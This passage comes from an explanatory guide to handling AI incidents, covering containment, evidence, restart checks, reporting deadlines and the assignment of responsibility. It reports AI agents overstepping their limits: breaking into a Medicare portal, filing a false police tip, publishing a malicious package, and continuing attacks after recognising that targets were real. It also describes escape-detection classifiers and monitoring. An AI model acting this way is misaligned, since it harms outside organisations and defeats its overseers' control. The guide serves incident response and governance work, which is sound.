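| End a session | One conversation | The same person can log in again | One customer has to start again |
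| Revoke a key | Every program or person using that key | Temporary tokens that someone obtained with the key may work until they expire | The retailer's own program stops until it has a new key |
| Suspend an account | Everything that account does | The same person can open another account | A victim of account theft or prompt injection loses access |
| Remove a tool | One kind of action, for all customers | Other tools may have the same fault | Customers have to arrange returns by phone |
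| Switch to a stricter or weaker model | Some bypass attempts, or the most capable help for an attacker | Faults outside the model, such as a missing database rule | More refusals of harmless questions, or worse answers |
| Shut the assistant down | Everything the assistant does | A thief can still use stolen credentials elsewhere | About 42,000 exchanges in a typical hour go unanswered or to human staff |

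The right step depends on where the fault is. At the retailer, the fault was in the returns tool, and removing the tool closed the gap for everyone. Suspending the account would have stopped one customer, but anyone else who found the gap could still have used it. A stricter model might have refused that customer's wording but accepted different wording.

A responder who doesn't yet know where the fault is should usually take a broad step that is easy to reverse, and narrow it later. If the fault exposes 20 orders a minute, spending ten minutes looking for the narrowest step would expose another 200, and customers' addresses can't be made private again once strangers have seen them. If 600 customers an hour use the returns tool, switching it off for those ten minutes would inconvenience about 100 of them, who can come back later.

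Developers normally replace a key by creating a new one, moving the program to it and then cancelling the old one, so the service never stops. If a thief is using the old key, the retailer has to cancel it first and accept an outage, which will be shorter if a spare key is ready.

The retailer should test a stricter or weaker model together with its detectors before it needs to switch to that model. A weaker model can give an attacker less expert help, but it may be easier to trick.

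Software can take the narrow steps without waiting for a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A false alarm in a test wastes only one run, but interrupting a customer's job that had been running for hours would do more harm.

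Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a configuration mistake let models reach the internet. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One system belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. Ending the session would not have removed the package or revoked the credentials. The registry's security systems removed the package, but only the company could revoke its credentials.

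### How quickly organisations think they can stop

ISACA (2026), an association for people who work in IT audit, security and related fields, polled more than 3,400 professionals. Of these, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in response to a security incident, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer.

Some respondents work in audit or privacy and would never have to halt anything themselves, so their organisations may have a procedure they haven't seen. The 32% also reported what they believed rather than a measured time. Even an hour can be slow, since a leak at the retailer's rate would expose 1,200 orders in that time.

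The retailer can measure its own response time in a rehearsal, from when on-call staff are paged to the assistant's last action. The last action matters more than the moment someone presses the switch, because an agent may still have jobs queued.

### What evidence to save first

Responders should first save whatever will disappear soonest. Sometimes their own work is what destroys it.

| Evidence | What may destroy it | What it can show |
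|---|---|---|
| The live session, including an agent's temporary files | Ending the session or restarting the server | What the assistant was doing when someone stopped it |
| The assistant's instructions, model version, tool permissions and thresholds | The engineers' repair | Why the guardrail failed |
| Prompts and responses | The retailer's 30-day deletion schedule | What the customer asked and what leaked |
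| The provider's record of the same requests | The provider's own schedule, or a zero-retention contract | What the provider's classifiers found |
| Records of logins, tool calls and orders opened | An intruder with administrator access | Whose data got out, and through which account |

If data is still leaking, the responder should stop the leak before copying any evidence, but can often do so without destroying that evidence. For example, the responder can disable the returns tool rather than delete it, to keep its code and settings, and can disconnect an agent's machine from the network rather than wipe it, to keep its files. The engineers should save the old settings before they write the fix, because by morning everyone may have forgotten exactly what the tool was allowed to do.

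The retailer should put the copies where neither the assistant nor its developers can change them, and record a hash of each file so anyone can later check that it is unaltered. It should also ask the provider to keep the matching requests, and list their IDs. The copies will contain strangers' names and addresses, so only the investigators should have access.

Good records can help investigators answer questions that nobody thought to ask at the time. Anthropic had stored the transcripts of its security tests, including the models' written reasoning, and could search 141,006 runs months later. In four runs against one company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real and kept attacking. A network log would have shown the attack, but not that the model had recognised the target was real.

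Missing records also limit what an organisation can rule out. If the retailer logged that the assistant opened an order but not which fields it displayed, the retailer could not tell whether the customer had seen the address. In ISACA's poll, only 43% of respondents were completely or fairly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to its leaders or regulators.

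### Checking that the system is safe to restart

The retailer's engineers have applied the database rule to the returns tool and want to switch the tool back on. They can first log in as a test customer and try to retrieve another customer's order through each of the assistant's tools. The rule produces the same result every time, so one refusal per tool is good evidence that the rule works there.

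A language model's answers vary, so checking a guardrail in the model takes repeated attempts. If an attack works one time in ten, a single replay will usually fail even if nobody has repaired the guardrail, and it takes 29 independent replays to have a 95% chance of seeing the attack succeed. The engineers should also try new wordings, since a repair may block only the exact text in the log.

Next, staff check that cancelled keys and sessions no longer work, and look for anything an intruder left behind, such as a new key, a newly registered device or a changed email address. They send a known bypass attempt to confirm that the alerts still arrive. They also search the records back to the day the returns tool was released, because other customers may have found the same gap earlier.

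The retailer can then restore the tool for 5% of customers and watch how many orders the assistant opens per exchange. If the figure stays near its usual 1.2, the retailer can restore the tool for everyone.

It helps to decide in advance what must happen before a halted activity resumes. In October 2026, Anthropic turned off internet access for Claude in all its internal testing. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), access will stay off until the company has confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably catch the behaviour that caused the problem. OpenAI took the compromised server offline before restarting its hacking tests in July, which removed one route but didn't show what else the agents could do.

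### Three agents that reached outside systems

In three cases from 2026, an AI company's own agent affected an outside organisation during internal training or testing. No user was trying to get past a guardrail, and the companies had written the tasks themselves, so a detector scanning the prompts for bypass attempts would have found little.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to recount how an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent, assigned to research medical spending, had first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then broke into the portal by sending instructions through the public reporting page, read program files and settings, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence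 that the agent accessed patients' records.

Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site for tips about unsolved murders, where the model submitted an invented sighting. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions forbade submitting "anything destructive" but did not rule out submitting forms.

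The third case is the set of tests in which Mythos 5 published its package. Anthropic had told three models to break into fictional companies on a practice network, but they broke into the systems of three real organisations instead. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* attributes the tests' open internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

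| Case | Event | Company found it | Company notified those affected | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |
| Anthropic's security tests | April, for the earliest | 24 July | 27 July | 12 to 16 weeks, for the earliest | 3 days |

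None of the affected organisations is known to have noticed before Anthropic contacted it. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in their records, marked as spam, after this contact. The two organisations that Anthropic reached about its security tests had not detected the intrusions, and as of 30 July it was still trying to reach the third. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* later reported that the same partner's tests had produced a fourth case and that Anthropic had notified everyone affected.

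The companies found all three cases by rereading old transcripts, not through a live alert. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. That day it saw signs of internet access and stopped all its cybersecurity tests, before it had identified any of the incidents. The models in those tests had run without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public service. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. An alert for any connection from a test machine to an address outside the practice network might have been enough.

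The nine days Anthropic took to tell the police are harder to justify than the three days in July. The company knew something had gone wrong when it found the tip, because it ended the test process that day. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) quotes the company as saying it notified the police "as soon as our technical review was complete". A fuller review can prevent a mistaken or incomplete notice, but a short warning on the first day would have let the police look for the tip themselves, with the details to follow. The police called the overall delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

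OpenAI's notice arrived by email at 2.42 a.m. in an inbox where the public can report security weaknesses. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email. A company that reports an intrusion by its own agent should keep trying until a person confirms receipt, as a paging system does. OpenAI later apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

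In its July report, Anthropic called the cases closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It later described Claude's actions as misaligned, though narrow in scope. When researchers altered a transcript to make it clearer that the system was real, Mythos 5 still attacked. Closing the internet connection therefore fixed only part of the problem.

### Who must report, to whom and by when

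The table lists the main reporting duties. The EU and New York entries describe the rules as of early 2026, when legislators were still amending some of them, so a company should check the current text before relying on a deadline.

| Law | Trigger | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk (applies since August 2025) | A serious incident, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The model's provider | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
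| EU code of practice for those models (voluntary) | The same, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Providers that have signed | The same | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems (due in August 2026, with a delay to December 2027 proposed for many) | A serious incident | The system's provider | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
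| California's SB 53 (applies since January 2026) | A critical safety incident | The developer of a frontier model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| SB 53, urgent cases | A critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A safety incident | Large developers of frontier models | The state | 72 hours |
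| EU and UK data-protection law (GDPR) | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The organisation that decides how the data is used | The data-protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | 72 hours for the authority, without undue delay for the people |

The retailer is not a model developer, and its support assistant would not normally count as a high-risk system. The data-protection rule would probably cover the leak, because a stranger could see about 280 customers' names, addresses and purchases. If the leak had happened on the provider's side, the provider would have had to tell the retailer without undue delay. US state breach laws often cover a narrower range of data, such as a name together with a social security or bank account number, so the same leak might not be reportable there.

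California's trigger is much narrower than the word "incident" suggests. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or copies them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
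- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

Based on the published facts, none of the three cases seems to meet that definition. Nobody died or was injured, and Anthropic says Claude never tried to conceal what it had done in the security tests. The law also requires a report to the state, not to the organisation whose computers the agent entered, so that organisation may depend on other laws or the company's goodwill to find out.

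Australia plans to close part of this gap. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a new regulator would be able to penalise AI companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. This is still a proposal, and the government has not defined "rapidly" in hours or days.

### When each clock starts

The fixed deadlines start when an organisation has evidence of a problem, not when the harm occurs. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and its 24 hours start when the developer discovers the imminent danger, which may be later. The EU code's deadlines start when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. New York's starts when the developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe one has happened. GDPR's 72 hours start when the organisation becomes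 aware of the breach, which European regulators take to mean that it is reasonably certain someone has compromised personal data.

If a 15-day limit from discovery had applied to the three cases, both of Anthropic's notices would have met it, but OpenAI's would not. Under a 72-hour limit, the police notice would also have been late. The July notices came three days after discovery, so whether they met that limit would have depended on the time of day. No limit that starts at discovery would have shortened the 72 days in which Anthropic did not know about the false tip. A company that searches its transcripts less often discovers fewer incidents, and so has fewer deadlines to meet. California's law partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

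A deadline that ran from the moment of harm would put more pressure on companies to look for incidents, but it would also penalise them for failing to report incidents they could not have known about. Making the first report easy would be simpler. California requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later. GDPR also lets an organisation supply information in stages. Neither law lets a company postpone the first report until it has finished its investigation.

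SB 53 does not define "discovering", so a company and a regulator could disagree about when a reporting period began. For the retailer's leak, it might have begun at 02:01, when the software raised the alert; at 02:08, when a person acknowledged it; or at 11:00, if lawyers took until then to confirm that the leak was reportable. Counting from 11:00 instead of 02:01 makes the 72-hour deadline about nine hours later.

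The responder should record separately when the software raised the alert, when a person first read it, when that person became reasonably sure that data had leaked, when the leak stopped, and when each outside party received notice. An entry such as "leak found overnight" would be useless in a dispute, as would a record reconstructed from memory a week later.

All times should be in UTC, because the people involved may be in different countries. The Medicare breach took place early on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in California. The false tip reached the Philadelphia police at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, which was already 19 July in UTC. If the retailer cannot tell which of its times the regulator will accept, it can report within 72 hours of 02:01.

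## Who holds primary responsibility

On the night of the retailer's leak, the secondary responder switched off the returns tool and the SOC took over the investigation. The engineers later applied the missing database rule. Each had a responsibility, but nobody had agreed to answer for the leak as a whole. A company that asks who is responsible for its AI can get several correct answers because "responsible" may refer to any of four roles.

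### Four roles in an incident

The responder handles alerts for one shift. The retailer could fairly criticise its secondary responder for reacting slowly, but not for a rule the developers forgot.

The incident commander directs the response by setting priorities, assigning tasks and deciding when the incident is over. In a small incident, the responder can also be the commander. In a larger one, someone searching the logs can't also coordinate engineers, lawyers and customer service. The commander needs temporary authority over more senior people, for example to stop a chief engineer from making a repair that would destroy evidence.

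The accountable owner decides before an incident how much risk to accept, finds the money for repairs afterwards, and answers for the outcome. The owner does not need to be available during the incident if other people have the authority to stop it.

Legal duties usually fall on a company. A retailer can tell a lawyer to report a leak, for example, but the retailer still has the duty to report it.

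Confusing these roles can lead to bad decisions under pressure. A responder who expects blame for lost sales may hesitate to switch off the assistant. A responder may also take on a decision that belongs to someone else. When OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the hacking test could continue, their job was to interpret the alert, but whether to accept the remaining risk was up to whoever owned the test.

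### What the surveys asked

Surveys of who is responsible for AI seem to contradict each other, and they sampled different groups. ISACA's (2026) poll had more than 3,400 respondents worldwide. Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) covers 300 IT and security professionals. Google paid for that survey and helped write the questions. Proofpoint's *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025) comes from Acuvity, an AI security company now part of Proofpoint, and covers 275 senior leaders at US companies with at least 500 employees. Schellman (2026), which audits companies' AI governance, commissioned a survey of 525 people at US companies of similar size.

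The CIO (chief information officer) usually runs a company's IT, and the CTO (chief technology officer) usually leads engineering. Only the Proofpoint entry in the table gives the exact question. The other entries are based on the organisations' own summaries.

| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| ISACA | Who is ultimately responsible if an AI system causes harm or serious error? | Board or executives 28%, CIO or CTO 18%, security chief 13%, don't know 20% |
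| Cloud Security Alliance | Who takes the lead in protecting AI? | Security team 53% |
| Proofpoint | "Who has primary responsibility for AI security in your organization?" | CIO or IT 29%, chief data officer 17.4%, infrastructure or operations 15%, security chief or team 14.5%, CTO or engineering 12.3%, shared 10.1% |
| Schellman | Who is ultimately accountable when AI-related risks emerge? | CIO or head of IT 37% |

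ISACA asked who answers for harm, while the alliance's result is about who protects AI systems. Both could be true of the same company, since a security team can protect an AI system that the board answers for. The answer options also affect the results. ISACA put the board and executives in one category, although a CIO is also an executive. Proofpoint divided technology staff among three categories, which together account for 56.3% of answers. Someone whose security team belongs to the IT department could reasonably have chosen either "CIO/IT Org" or "CISO/Security Org" (the CISO is the security chief). Proofpoint also writes that CIOs "control 29% of AI security decisions", but 29% is the share of respondents who chose "CIO/IT Org".

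Differences between the questions explain less of the gap between the alliance's 53% and Proofpoint's 14.5%, because both questions concern the security of AI. Chance would account for only a few percentage points in samples of this size. Differences in who was surveyed may account for more. The alliance surveyed IT and security staff, who might tend to name their own team, while Proofpoint also included risk and compliance leaders.

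Wording doesn't explain much of the difference between Schellman's 37% and ISACA's 18% either, because both asked who is ultimately accountable when something goes wrong. Schellman surveyed only larger US companies, and responses to ISACA's survey varied by region. According to KBI.Media's *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and ROI, ISACA Research Find*, half of the respondents in Oceania named boards and executives, compared with 28% overall. To measure the effect of wording, a researcher would have to ask the same people several of these questions.

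Board members and executives also disagree about who is responsible for AI. Gerut (2026), in *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree*, reports a survey of 108 people by Pearl Meyer, a consultancy on executive pay and leadership. Among board members, 90% said the company's top executives and the people who report to them were responsible for leading on AI. The executives were split over who was accountable for AI strategy: 32% said the top executives as a group, 27% individual business leaders, 22% the level below the top, and 17% the heads of functions such as finance and legal.

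The sample is small, and answers to a question about strategy don't show who would be held responsible for an incident. But directors who think responsibility is already settled have little reason to make the executives assign it.

### Six candidates and three incidents

A suitable owner could have helped prevent the incident and can decide what happens to the system afterwards. Three incidents at the retailer give each candidate a different test:

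- A thief gets the key for the program that writes product descriptions from a supplier's computers, and sells access to it.
- A bypass attempt succeeds and exposes other people's orders, as on the night of the leak.
- The assistant tells a customer that it is safe to mix bleach with a limescale remover. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, and the customer needs hospital treatment. There was no intruder and no alert.

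| Candidate | Stolen key | Exposed orders | Harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security chief | Good: sets the rules for keys and runs the SOC | Fair: can investigate, but did not launch the returns tool | Poor: has no say over product advice |
| Technology chief | Good: the engineers create and replace keys | Good: the engineers forgot the rule and can add it | Fair: can change the assistant, but does not know the products |
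| Chief AI officer | Poor: does not manage keys or suppliers | Fair: knows how guardrails fail | Fair: can require tests before launch |
| Business owner (head of customer service) | Poor: may not know that the key exists | Good: can delay or withdraw the tool | Good: decides what the assistant may advise on |
| Committee | Poor: too slow | Fair: can review the tool before launch | Fair: can include a product safety expert |
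| Board | Poor: too far from the work | Poor: the same | Poor: the same |

**The security chief** already has a team that investigates intrusions at all hours, and a stolen AI key is much like any other stolen credential. But the team can't protect a key that nobody has listed. IANS Research's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) found that only 21% of organisations keep a dedicated inventory of non-human identities, such as service accounts, and only 14% include them in access reviews. The security chief can require an inventory so that these identities are listed.

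Responsibility for the other two incidents is harder to assign, because the security chief did not decide to launch the returns tool or let the assistant discuss chemicals. A veto over new AI features would help, but a security chief who answers for every failure and gains nothing from the product has a reason to refuse too much. Deloitte, which sells advice on this subject, thinks security chiefs should help define the controls without becoming the "default owner of the business outcome". In its survey of 662 technology leaders at organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, only 49% reported having a security chief.

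**The technology chief** controls the engineers, and so can have the missing rule added and every similar tool checked. But Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) argues that the executive who approves an AI tool is usually also the one who answers for its failures, and so has an incentive to see the tool as low-risk. The published figures don't show how common this is. In Schellman's survey, 42% named the CIO or head of IT as responsible for purchasing and 37% as accountable for risk, so anywhere from zero to 37% could have named this executive for both. An executive who will answer for a bad purchase also has a reason to check it first. Schellman recommends keeping a single executive in charge, but having security, legal and other departments contribute to the decision.

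Some AI systems reach a company without the technology chief's involvement. *CIOs are being held accountable for AI they don’t fully control* (2026), a CIO.com article, reports on an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives. Two-thirds of the CIOs and CTOs were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control.

**A chief AI officer** could apply the same rules to every AI system in the company. HSBC has appointed one. However, *The rise of AI accountability* (2026), from the British standards organisation BSI, finds that companies typically create the post to drive strategy and speed up adoption. An officer with adoption targets has at least as strong a conflict of interest as the technology chief. The retailer could also judge the officer on incidents, but the officer would still not control the keys or the customer service staff. The post makes more sense at a company whose main product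 is AI.

**The business owner** of the assistant is the head of customer service, who chose to use it, sets its purpose and benefits from the savings. Deloitte recommends giving every significant use of AI a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner. It says that having one accountable owner makes it clear who answers for the outcome.

The head of customer service, as the assistant's business owner, probably can't read a database rule but can ask an engineer to confirm in writing that each tool applies it, and delay the launch until that happens. A more serious worry is that switching off the assistant would hurt the owner's results, so the retailer can let responders stop it without the owner's consent. The business owner is a poor choice to hold responsibility for stolen keys, because one theft at a supplier may expose keys from five departments.

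**A committee** can combine knowledge that no single executive has. For the question about bleach, it could include an engineer, a lawyer and someone who knows the products. In a survey of 300 senior leaders at Fortune 500 companies by Sedgwick, a risk and claims administrator, 70% of the companies had AI risk committees but only 14% were fully ready to deploy AI (Fortune, 2025). Readiness depends on many other things, so this doesn't show that committees fail. But each member can assume another will act, and the committee can't meet at two in the morning. If the company makes the chair answer for the committee's decisions, the chair becomes the accountable owner and the committee advises.

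**The board** doesn't run the product and can replace the executives who do. But directors depend on what those executives tell them, and only 54% of the organisations in Schellman's survey regularly report on AI governance to the board or top executives. In ISACA's *Amid nonstop headlines and hype, what's really happening with AI inside organizations* (2026), the privacy executive Ulrika Dellrud notes that only 38% of practitioners are confident in their board's understanding of AI risks. Training would help, but even a well-informed director would not have known that a particular tool lacked a rule. The board can be responsible for whether each AI system has an owner with enough authority and money. If the head of customer service had asked three times for a security test and the company had refused to pay, much of the blame would belong to more senior people.

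On these arguments, the business owner should answer for what the system does, and the security chief for stolen credentials. The arguments rest on who has authority and knowledge, because there is little evidence about results. BSI found little to suggest that any one arrangement consistently works better than the others or prevents failures best.

### How provider and deployer divide responsibility

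The leak came from a missing rule in the retailer's software, so the provider could not have prevented it. If a new jailbreak had instead bypassed the model's safeguards at forty businesses, only the provider could have fixed the model. Each business would still have to explain to its customers why the assistant had access to their addresses.

Responsibility for a stolen key depends largely on where the thief got it. If it came from the retailer's supplier, the retailer has to cancel the key and pursue the supplier, while the provider can help by noticing the unusual use and suspending the key. If it came from the provider's own systems, the provider has a much weaker case for billing the retailer.

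Both companies contributed to the harmful advice. The provider trained a model that gave a dangerous answer, and the retailer let it discuss chemicals without adequate testing. The customer will probably complain to the retailer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger for wrong information its website chatbot gave about a discount. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

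Schellman goes further and states that companies remain liable for the AI inside products they buy. A company can sensibly plan on that assumption, but the law and the contract determine how the cost is ultimately divided.

A contract can settle who pays, but it can't remove a duty that the law places on the retailer. Software suppliers commonly cap the damages they will pay, so the retailer shouldn't assume that it could recover the full cost of a large leak. It should try to get clear terms on these points:

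- how quickly each company must tell the other about an incident, and at which staffed contact point
- how long the provider will keep the matching requests as evidence
- who may suspend a key, and who pays for a thief's usage
- how much notice the provider gives before it changes the model
- who tests each guardrail

A written agreement on who had to check the internet connection might have prevented the misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner.

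Under official guidance, companies should assign responsibility but can choose the person. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, makes executive leaders responsible for decisions about AI risk. It also recommends documenting people's roles and planning for failures in high-risk AI from other companies. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that companies can be certified against, requires defined responsibilities and accountable leaders but no dedicated AI executive, according to BSI, which sells training in the standard. One of its controls covers dividing responsibilities between an organisation, its suppliers and its customers. A company could follow both documents and still give responsibility to someone who has no power to change the system.

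### Whom the AI companies name

The leading AI companies publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. These frameworks mostly identify who approves a release, which does not establish who is accountable for an incident.

Anthropic comes closest to naming one person. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The officer is responsible for carrying out the policy, including making sure the work has enough resources. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The trust is an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. Since April 2026 it has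 also been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, according to Anthropic's version history of the policy.

The policy partly addresses the conflict of interest that Schellman describes. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy to someone other than the officer, and if the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. But two people share the final decision on releases, and the officer's listed duties do not include directing incident response.

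OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, assigns responsibility to companies and doesn't name a person as the accountable owner. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's board oversees severe risks for EU purposes.

For incidents, the framework refers to unnamed response teams and two plans, one for AI safety and one for cybersecurity. The break-in at Hugging Face could have fallen under both, and the framework does not specify who is in charge when both apply.

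Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on safeguards for new models, "OpenAI Leadership" approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported a reorganisation of the team that assessed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes OpenAI's reply that it had not disbanded the team, and that the research leaders involved all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. OpenAI has thus publicly named the person they report to, but in a press statement rather than in the framework.

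Google relies on groups to approve model releases: Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, alongside a council of senior managers and members of the parent company's board (Google, 2026). Google DeepMind (2025) had referred only to "the appropriate corporate governance body". Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 version, calls the new governance section thin and finds limited accountability to outsiders.

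All three companies may name individual owners in internal documents, but without a public name, an organisation harmed by one of their agents has to find the right person itself. OpenAI had a similar problem finding the right person to notify about the Medicare breach, and sent its notice to a general inbox.

### A responsibility table for the retailer

Many companies have not documented who is responsible for their AI agents. In Schellman's *2026 State of AI Governance* (2026), 54% of organisations testing or using agents had assigned clear roles and accountability for the agents' decisions. Only 44% of all organisations surveyed had documented procedures for AI incidents.

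The retailer could use a table like this one. The people in it are invented, but the real table should also include names, because a job title can stay on a list long after the post becomes vacant.

| Event or task | Accountable owner | Who does the work | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a key or service account | Ana Ruiz, security chief | SOC and the program's engineers | The system's business owner, the provider |
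| The assistant exposes customers' data | Tom Okafor, head of customer service | Engineers and SOC | Security chief, legal team |
| The assistant gives harmful advice | Tom Okafor, head of customer service | Engineers and product safety staff | Legal team, the provider |
| The assistant gets a new tool | Tom Okafor, head of customer service | Engineers, who test it | Security chief, who can refuse it |
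| Alerts fail to reach the on-call responder | Ana Ruiz, security chief | SOC | Engineers |
| The company may have to notify regulators or customers | Ruth Adler, head of legal | Privacy staff | SOC, which supplies the times |
| The provider's contract needs agreeing or changing | Mei Chen, technology chief | Purchasing staff | Legal team, security chief |
| An incident fits several rows, or none | Sam Reid, chief operating officer | The incident commander's team | Owners of the affected systems |
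| An AI system has no owner | Helen Marsh, chief executive | Heads of department | The board, which checks once a year |

The incident rows describe what happened, not why, because nobody knows the cause at the start. If the 01:52 login turned out to come from a stolen customer account, Okafor would still answer for the exposed orders. Okafor could require the engineers to make changes, even though they report to Chen. Without that authority, Okafor would be accountable for work that someone else controls.

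The responder can remove a tool, and the incident commander can shut down the assistant. Neither needs Okafor's permission, because the table doesn't give owners command of the response. Each owner needs a deputy with the same authority, since incidents also happen during holidays.

The retailer can check the table by asking ten employees, including a few who take customers' calls, who is responsible for the advice about bleach. If they give different names, the retailer learns that responsibility is unclear before an incident occurs.
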